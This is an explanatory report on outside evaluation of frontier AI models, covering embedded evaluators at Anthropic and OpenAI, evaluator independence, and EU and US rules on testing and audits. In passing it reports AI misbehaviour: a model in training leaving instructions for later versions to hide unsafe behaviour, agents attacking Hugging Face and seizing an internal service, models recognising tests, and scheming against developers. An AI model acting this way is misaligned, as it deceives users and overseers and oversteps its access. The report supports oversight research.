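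An operator can sometimes keep a test mostly realistic without a live internet connection. In high-risk tests, OpenAI allows only stored copies of web pages, and only where a task needs them. An agent can read the stored documentation but cannot attack the site that hosts the original. The agent may notice that it cannot post anything, but many real company networks have similar restrictions.

How much realism a test loses also depends on its purpose. Testers looking for unsafe behaviour can often simulate the agent's whole environment, as an ordinary Petri test does, so an email that the agent "sends" goes nowhere. Tests of hacking ability need real software for the agent to attack, but the operator can run a copy of it inside the sandbox.

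Testers face a similar choice about whether to switch off a product's safeguards. OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could cut their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Tests with those protections on are safer and closer to what customers use, but they do not show the most a model can do. An operator could therefore reserve its strictest isolation for tests with the protections off.

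The accidents revealed behaviour that Anthropic's audits had missed. Anthropic's new test with no permitted solution is a better way to look for such behaviour than testing agents on the real internet, because it recreates the pressure to cheat without exposing anyone else's systems. However, it will be informative only if models don't recognise it as a test, and the experiments by Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest that this will be hard to achieve.

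## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI never planned to release the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face, so a check before release would not have covered it. Outsiders working inside the company might have tested it. In September 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to bring in embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. The agreements they have made since differ in what the evaluators can see, which questions they can ask and what they can publish.

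### The case for testing during training

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, argues that outsiders should assess a model's training as well as the finished model, because those who see only the final checkpoint are too late to catch risks that appear during training or the developer's internal use. Some of the claims behind this argument have better support than others.

There is direct evidence that worrying behaviour can begin during training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, had begun leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Because OpenAI found this itself, the case shows that training records contain useful evidence but doesn't show that outsiders are needed to find it.

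Apollo Research (2026) points out that tests of the final checkpoint may miss such behaviour because of evaluation awareness, the model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Earlier checkpoints might also recognise a test, so testing more of them only partly solves the problem. Records of what the training rewarded are more useful here because they don't depend on how the model behaves when tested.

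The best-supported claim is that a model can do harm before release. METR's *Updates*, a list of the nonprofit's work, includes a January 2025 post arguing that testing before deployment is an inadequate way to manage AI risk. The accidents of summer 2026 are hard to reconcile with any other view.

Apollo also argues that outsiders can make a developer's claims more credible in a way the developer cannot, by inspecting confidential training material and publishing only their conclusion. It says they can also build up expertise in scheming and use it at several companies, none of which needs that expertise to sell its products. Apollo accepts that developers will always understand their own training runs better. It has an interest in the argument because it does this kind of work. The public also has to trust an evaluator whose evidence it cannot see.

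Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside teams use their own methods to test early checkpoints before deployment. Access to the training itself, including its data, rewards and records, is newer. This access should supplement tests of the final checkpoint rather than replace them, because customers use the final version and late training can change how the model behaves.

### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting company Accenture, on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic promised access "comparable to an employee's", with the exact details "still being worked out", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

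Anthropic next started to give a METR team employee-like access, the company said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

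The embedded evaluators still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it aims to share such details when the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

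METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without a company veto, but Anthropic can require it to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has much weaker rights than METR. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. Anthropic has also defined an intermediate arrangement, in which an evaluator gets more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval but lacks METR's employee-like access.

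Anthropic said in October that all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Accenture, whose job explicitly includes red-teaming, therefore had less access and weaker publication rights than METR at that point, despite the promise of access like an employee's. The Accenture investment covers five years, while NDTV's report gives no end date for METR's team.

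### OpenAI's first phase

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Together they cover a wider range of methods than Anthropic's partners, but each has a narrower job than METR has at Anthropic. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe the division of work:

| Evaluator | Subject | Freedom to choose questions and methods |
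|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Tests four agreed claims, with tools and computing from OpenAI |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, its monitoring system | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests after training | Starts from OpenAI's tests |
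| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | Uses its own platform, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on the remaining questions. This directly applies Apollo's argument about timing, because two of the four claims concern what happens in training or inside the company.

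The evaluators' access depends on what each assessment needs. OpenAI's list of possible resources includes checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with its researchers. Apollo can query intermediate checkpoints and see the rewards given in training. UA.News reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons.

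OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else contacts the evaluators, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That rule could discourage the employees evaluators most need to hear from, such as someone who thinks a manager ignored a warning.

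### Tools and computing

Embedded evaluators need automation even more than developers do, because there are so few of them. At 15 minutes per transcript, six people could read 960 transcripts in a 40-hour week. Reading the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched after its accidents would take them nearly three years.

Embedded evaluators don't have to rely entirely on the developer's tools. METR can design its own searches at OpenAI, as well as experiments to draw out hidden behaviour, and Goodfire brings its own software. Reports of METR's agreement with Anthropic are clearer about its use of Anthropic's tools than about any tools it might bring itself. OpenAI's list of shared resources does not include GPT-Red, its in-house tester model, though embedded evaluators would be the obvious outsiders to try it.

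It is harder for evaluators to get computing power independently of the developer. OpenAI is supplying Apollo's computing power. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access and free tokens, as METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains. Even a well-funded evaluator could not avoid relying on the developer, because an unreleased model normally runs only on computers its developer controls.

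A developer that supplies the computing power can limit the number of tests, and may be able to see which tests the evaluators run. The two sides could agree on a computing budget in advance, which the evaluators could use without asking permission for each test. The developer might still see the tests, but it could not cut off a line of inquiry that was starting to produce unfavorable results.

### Control over unfavourable findings

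Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, partly to protect trade secrets. The terms have improved since the summer, though unevenly.

In June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR and Redwood Research then each sent one person into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to test the system that monitors the company's AI agents. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

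| Assessment | What the developer could remove | What the evaluator could say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Its staff had to approve the whole post | METR disclosed the need for approval |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, July–August | Sensitive information | Could not disclose redactions independently |
| METR on Anthropic's pace of research, August–October | Any non-public information | Could disclose redactions and say whether its findings depended on them |
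| METR embedded at Anthropic, from October | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Can say whether redactions were justified |
| Apollo embedded at OpenAI, agreed in November | Confidential information | Can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

In the announcement quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo writes that OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". UA.News reports a similar limit on what OpenAI can withhold from Apollo.

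It can still make a conclusion much less convincing by removing the evidence behind it. Information from conversations with employees has even less protection. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor, and Apollo finds no record of it. Apollo cannot publish the information unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can still say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

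These terms come from Apollo's agreement alone and don't show whether METR, Transluce and Goodfire have the same protection for unfavourable findings. OpenAI does say that all its assessors can publish after it redacts confidential information.

METR, a nonprofit, says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, and also wrote that they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

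Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing that disagreement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his defence that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could have helped other developers move faster. He added that the study predated the embedded evaluator programme and was separate from it, so the redactions were not made under the October terms.

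Neither company has to take any particular action after a bad finding. After the summer test of its monitoring system, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace and further safety measures. Each company chose its own response, and outsiders could mainly check whether the company carried it out.

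### Payment and other business

On the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter about evaluator independence. They wrote that a frontier AI company should not own or govern an independent evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that payment must not depend on the findings. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports the letter and the terms of the deal.

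Accenture is the hardest case. It helps businesses and governments deploy AI, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with a leading supplier of models. Anthropic presents this experience as an advantage because Accenture knows how companies use AI in practice. A consultant may know where customers get into trouble but be reluctant to call a product it works with unsafe.

Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Direct payment does not break the letter's rule unless the amount depends on the findings. But an evaluator hoping to keep a client for five years may soften its criticism even if it gets paid whatever it finds. Anthropic says that it is paying because the work is urgent, and that governments or a shared fund should eventually pay instead. The deal is not exclusive, so Accenture can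 work for other developers and Anthropic can hire other evaluators.

By October Anthropic had set a stricter standard, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may be large enough to meet this standard as a company, but the team doing the work, whose judgement matters most, could still depend heavily on Anthropic's money.

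METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could withstand losing a developer's goodwill better than most nonprofits. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Refusing company money answers only part of this criticism, because social ties and donors' interests can also affect judgement. METR's published disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that these influences have not silenced it.

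Free tokens are a smaller concern. OpenAI provided $400,000 worth for the Hugging Face investigation, less than 1% of METR's recent commitments. Evaluators that receive free tokens should still disclose the amount, as METR did here.

Goodfire looks less like an independent check. OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of its work, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is debugging help for the developer rather than an audit. Boise State Public Radio did not report whether OpenAI pays Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire, which readers will need to know when the assessments appear.

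### Dependence on access and the size of the teams

Developers choose their evaluators, and an evaluator that offends them may not be invited back. METR acknowledged this pressure during the Hugging Face investigation. The companies that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

So far, however, METR has kept its access despite publishing criticism. It released an unflattering account of the Hugging Face attack in August and described flaws in OpenAI's monitoring in October, and OpenAI still chose it in November. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because both companies were under heavy public pressure and had signed the White House accord, which calls for outside evaluation. A company under less public scrutiny might be less tolerant of criticism.

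Developers reasonably fear that evaluators who work at several companies could carry secrets to a rival or have them stolen. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. In the summer pilot, OpenAI lent the evaluators computers that never left its premises and had someone accompany the evaluators on site. Such precautions protect secrets without restricting what evaluators can conclude.

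Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that the evaluators will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and that some material will go unread. Anthropic compares them to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks, but Krell notes that banks get whole teams of examiners and have decades of experience with the process.

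Small teams can still find a lot. In early 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. At the $100 an hour in the invented opening example, three 40-hour weeks would cost $12,000. If "several" means at least three, labour would be at most $4,000 per vulnerability, excluding computing and preparation. That is up to twice the invented human team's $2,000, but ordinary outside testers could not have reached these internal weaknesses.

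Longer assessments are still cheap by the industry's standards. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic's pace of research took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for just over eleven weeks. At $100 an hour, that comes to roughly $110,000 of labour. Apollo's six people will do two person-years of work in four months, or roughly $384,000 at the same wage. Specialists may earn much more, but even at three times that wage, money is unlikely to be the reason the teams are small.

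Krell is right that a small team can give only limited assurance about what it hasn't read. OpenAI's four evaluators with different methods have an advantage here over Anthropic's single evaluator with full access, as long as each of the four can see enough to do its job.

### Altman's pledge and the dismissals at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Mowshowitz welcomes the November agreements, partly because nobody forced OpenAI to make them, and approves of the partners. But he concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's promise. He also notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the promise.

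The terms support him, since an ordinary employee does not need permission to talk to a colleague about work. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four evaluators can read Slack, the messaging system OpenAI's staff use, and that only two seem able to talk to employees at all. Slack messages could show whether staff had doubts about a test that were never officially recorded.

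OpenAI replied that it expects the relationships to deepen and that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and can request formal statements about what they learn informally. The reply is a fair defence of starting small, but it doesn't defend the original promise, which had no such limits.

OpenAI has also dismissed three safety employees, who later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's September statement "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

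Boise State Public Radio's report includes OpenAI's defence of the evaluation programme but not its reasons for the dismissals. OpenAI may have fired the employees for reasons unrelated to their support for outside evaluation, and their statements do not establish otherwise. Whatever the reasons, anyone can check Korbak's criticism of the programme by comparing the promise with Apollo's terms. The dismissals may still affect the evaluators' work if they make other employees less willing to talk to the evaluators.

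### Access and evidence

Even with complete access to a company's offices and files, an evaluator may not learn whether a model is safe. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up this problem.

METR researchers studying Anthropic held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training and staff. According to Bot Mutiny, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and left both METR's and Anthropic's researchers uncertain.

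Embedded evaluators can miss faults, just as automated tools can, so a clean result from either doesn't prove that a training run was safe. Readers may assume it does if a developer announces that outsiders looked at its largest run and found nothing. Planting known faults in the records the evaluators search would give some idea of how much they miss.

This is a reason to publish the questions, methods and detection rates along with the conclusions, so that readers can judge how much to trust a clean result. It does not justify reducing evaluators' access, since METR could not have made its estimate without it.

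### Conditions for independence

An evaluator needs enough money from other sources to be able to stop working with a developer. Donations make this possible for METR for now, but a few donors can have their own interests, and donations may not support enough evaluators for the whole industry. If all large developers paid fixed amounts into a fund that somebody else distributed, one company's payment would not depend on one evaluator's report.

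The evaluator also has to choose at least some of the questions. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one training run that it and the company have agreed on. If the worst behaviour occurred in a smaller run, METR might not see it. Letting evaluators pick from a complete list of runs would reduce this risk without giving them unlimited time or data.

Private conversation is the hardest access requirement to meet. METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about limits on access and redactions. OpenAI's approved list falls short of the proposal for private interviews, and under the company's formal confirmation rule, information from an interview may never be published. Anthropic comes much closer by allowing staff to talk to METR as they would to a colleague.

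Embedded evaluators need a guaranteed publication date as well as protection from vetoes. The UK institute's report on GPT-6 Astra came out too late for the model's first customers to consider it. If an embedded evaluator's report also came out after release, the public would lose much of the benefit of early access, although the developer could still use the findings.

The biggest gap is power over releases. The terms reported by NDTV and Boise State Public Radio don't mention a right for any evaluator to delay or block one. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change, while METR can only publish and hope that Anthropic listens. A developer could usefully promise not to release a model until it had publicly answered an evaluator's serious findings. But it could withdraw that promise if competition intensified, so a lasting power over releases would have to come from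 law.

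## Laws and agreements that say who must test

By December 2026, the European Union required adversarial testing (red-teaming) of the most capable models. Illinois had passed a law requiring yearly outside audits starting in 2028. California had set up a voluntary scheme, and six American companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. A bill in Congress would let the federal government suspend a dangerous model. None of these measures guarantees outsiders the right to red-team a model before its release.

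### Model tests and compliance audits

Some of these measures call for an audit of whether a company follows the rules, including its own, rather than a test of its models. Suppose a company promises in its published rules to do 1,000 automated red-teaming runs before each release. An auditor who finds records of all 1,000 will report that the company complied, even if every run was in English and the model gives dangerous answers in Swahili. A red team working in Swahili could find those answers, but it would not learn that the company had skipped half its runs on the previous model.

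The Illinois law makes developers hire an outsider to audit their compliance, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Even lawyers' summaries can confuse this with auditing the models themselves. The headline of DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) refers to "third-party audits of AI models".

Audits can catch problems that model tests miss. If OpenAI had promised in its rules to monitor models' reasoning in the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, an auditor could have reported the lapse without prompting the model. But an auditor can report a breach only of promises the company has made, so a company with weak rules may pass easily.

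### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these measures that legally requires adversarial testing by name. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The threshold in the Illinois law and the bill in Congress is ten times higher, at 10²⁶, so the EU's duty also covers models trained with less computation.

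The developer can do this testing itself. The Act's preamble mentions both internal and independent external testing, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes outside evaluation under the Act as a recommendation.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Developers can sign it as a way to show that they comply with the Act. Those that do promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions:

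- The new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through a full assessment.
- The developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions are sensible, but the developer is the first to judge whether each one applies. The second could also apply often while evaluators are scarce. A company can avoid these promises by refusing to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but it must then show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

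Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself. Article 92 allows this when a company's documents are not enough to judge its compliance, or when the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, whereas the UK institute depends on developers' cooperation. But the Commission does not have to evaluate any particular model, and a developer does not need its approval to release one.

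### Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, and its audit requirement covers those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

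The act does not mention adversarial testing. It requires the company's framework to describe how the company uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but sets no minimum number of tests and no deadline for them. The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments, including how much third parties were involved, before or when it releases a new model.

From 2028, an outsider must audit the company every year. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the act's rules on its framework, including the duty to follow it, and assesses the company's internal controls. The audits aren't tied to model releases, so a company could release several models between one audit and the next.

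The law firm Cooley (2026) sees a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work as intended. An audit can show this, but it can't show how many faults a company's tests miss.

Lawmakers amended the Illinois bill to meet some objections from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others, according to My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The amendments clarified auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of company secrets, and moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

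### California and the White House accord

California's governor signed two bills on 9 September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems and models for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027. The office of its author, Senator McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary, so developers have no duty under it to commission a test or an audit.

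If a developer does get an assessment, its value will depend on the standard the assessor used, because a model can meet every legal requirement and still have faults that no law mentions. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 813 distinguished between a minimum standard, which meant meeting California's legal requirements, and an advanced standard for systems that went substantially beyond them.

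The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, NPR reports. Because of the word "or", a company could keep the promise by hiring an auditor who never tests a model. OpenAI's November agreements with four evaluators include work on models, but another company could do much less, and no court would enforce the promise.

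### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require outsiders to judge whether a developer's rules are good enough. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July. The House referred it to two committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of 9 September.

The bill has two levels of outside review. A developer counts as "large" if, over the previous three years, it spent at least $1 billion on AI development and had revenue above $50 million. It would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. A "very large" developer, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, this organisation would report on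 whether the developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards were adequate. The assessment would include models used only inside the company, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

"Adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Red-teaming can help estimate the risk but not the benefits, so two competent organisations could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the developer should pass.

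The bill doesn't require any particular test. An organisation applying for a licence would propose its own methods, which could include automated red-teaming, and could lose the licence if those methods became obsolete. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, considers this flexibility an advantage over technical standards fixed in law. The word "red-teaming" appears only in a part that limits state laws, which would stop states from requiring developers to disclose red-teaming results about catastrophic risks.

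That part would also override state audit requirements, probably including Illinois's, and could leave a gap in audits. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, Illinois could not enforce its audits from January 2028, but the first federal audits would not be due until July 2028. Illinois's own way to avoid duplication is less abrupt. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that developers can satisfy the state's act by following equivalent federal rules once the state has approved them.

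Both measures would require developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. Illinois counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face attack might not have qualified on that ground. The federal bill has no such condition, so OpenAI's discovery on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service might have been enough to start the 72-hour period.

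An older Senate bill, proposed in 2025 by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the government for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Energy Department would run the programme, and companies that did not comply would be fined at least $1 million a day. Congress has not passed the bill.

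### Payment, publication and penalties

| Measure | Who pays | Who sees the results | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer, for the tests it must run | The Commission; sometimes the public, in summary | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall of the model |
| Illinois audit | Developer | State officials and the public, with redactions | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
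| FRONTIER Act audit | Developer | Federal officials; the public, with redactions | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act licensed assessment | Developer hires the organisation | Commerce Department in full; the public, with redactions | The same fines; suspension of the model if the risk is imminent |

The developer chooses and pays its auditor in Illinois, and would do so under the federal bill. Both texts forbid financial interests between the two companies and payment that depends on the findings, but an auditor still has the wish to be hired again next year. The bill's licensing rules for verification organisations go further. They would require an organisation to prove its independence from the AI industry, and it could lose its licence for approving a model that turned out to be inadequately protected.

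The federal bill also handles secrecy better. In Illinois, the developer receives the audit report first and has 30 days to publish a redacted version and send it to state officials. Under the bill, a licensed organisation would send its assessment to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, and officials could review a redaction that seemed too broad. The organisation would also have a right to information from the developer's staff, whereas Apollo currently depends on a list of employees chosen by OpenAI.

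For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1 million (0.01% of revenue) for a first violation in Illinois and $300 million (3%) in the EU. Such a company might treat the Illinois fine as a cost of doing business.

Only the EU's Act and the federal bill include powers to take a model out of use. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend its development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. Most failures that red teams find would not meet that standard. For example, a model that encourages a user's delusions can do serious harm without threatening 50 people in one incident.

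### Uninvited testers

People also test models uninvited, usually after release and through an ordinary account. They risk losing the account or facing a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that AI companies' terms of service forbade much of this research. It reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. Replacing lost accounts can cost hundreds of dollars.

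The risk also affects what researchers study. Some choose milder problems because they fear how the company would react to worse ones. Others prefer models they can download and test on their own computers, where nobody can suspend their accounts.

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises to researchers who act in good faith. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them, including under US laws on computer hacking and on bypassing copyright protections. The technical safe harbour is a promise to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and to reinstate any suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would stay within the agreed systems, avoid harming users, stop if they came across private data, report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for about 90 days.

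A company could not be the sole judge of who had acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were at the time. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and issue access keys so that each test can be traced to its source. The companies' promises would not protect anyone from criminal prosecution, which only governments can rule out.

The response to the proposal has been patchy. After reading a draft, OpenAI extended its existing protection to research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues found the new wording ambiguous. Anthropic and OpenAI later offered rewards for jailbreaks, but only to testers they had accepted. In October 2024 the US Librarian of Congress refused to exempt AI safety research from the copyright rule against bypassing technical protections.

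The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to the proposal. Its signatories promise to give selected outside evaluators free access after release and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing or publishing in good faith. This protection does not cover people who never applied or whom the company turned down.

The American texts give outside researchers even less protection. The Illinois act protects certain employees who report dangers, and the federal bill would protect licensed verification organisations from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Both let members of the public report serious incidents to the government, but neither protects outside researchers if the company closes their accounts for finding one.

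Automated tools make it harder for companies to allow outside testing. Dreadnode's agent averaged about 43 trials a minute, many of them asking for something harmful. To the company, that looks much like a criminal searching for a jailbreak. Blocking all such traffic would stop outsiders from using the most efficient method, but if the company exempted everyone who claimed to be a researcher, criminals would soon make the same claim.

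Access keys from a trusted body would help automated campaigns because the company could recognise their traffic before its filters reacted. An appeal after a suspension is less useful, since a week's delay could end the campaign. The duty to report flaws promptly also needs adjusting, because a researcher who forwarded all of an agent's findings unchecked would mostly be leaving the company to review them. Registered testers could agree to a limit on testing speed and have a person check findings before reporting them. If their agent can use tools, they also need the isolation that OpenAI's tests lacked, because an autonomous agent will not reliably stop when it reaches private data.

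### The dispute over mandatory outside testing

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. He told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators. SecureBio's experience testing GPT-6 Astra supports his claim. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its work but then got only four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, says evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

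A second argument is that everyone should face the same rules. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors prefer uniform national standards to a "fifty-state patchwork", according to Representative Obernolte's office. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has backed the approach shared by California, New York and Illinois as the basis of a national standard, although only Illinois also requires an audit. Uniform rules would also protect a careful developer from losing customers to a rival that skips outside tests.

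The shortage of evaluators is the most practical objection. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of the nonprofit Fathom, says there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, says that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. Neither point amounts to opposition, and Fathom has campaigned for laws on independent verification.

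The number of people needed may be manageable. If ten developers each released four major models a year, and each model needed four specialist teams of six people for 20 business days, testing would take 19,200 person-days a year, or about 87 people working 220 days each. Training that many specialists would take time, and releases tend to cluster, but a law could start with the most capable models.

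Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, thinks researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. A law that specified today's tests could therefore keep flawed ones in use. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports an example from Anthropic. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test of refusals, but it would fail a person who needed sympathy and information about where to get help. Developers would also have a strong incentive to train models to pass any test written into law. These problems are a good reason to let evaluators choose the tests, as the FRONTIER Act would, but not a reason to drop requirements that evaluators get enough time and access.

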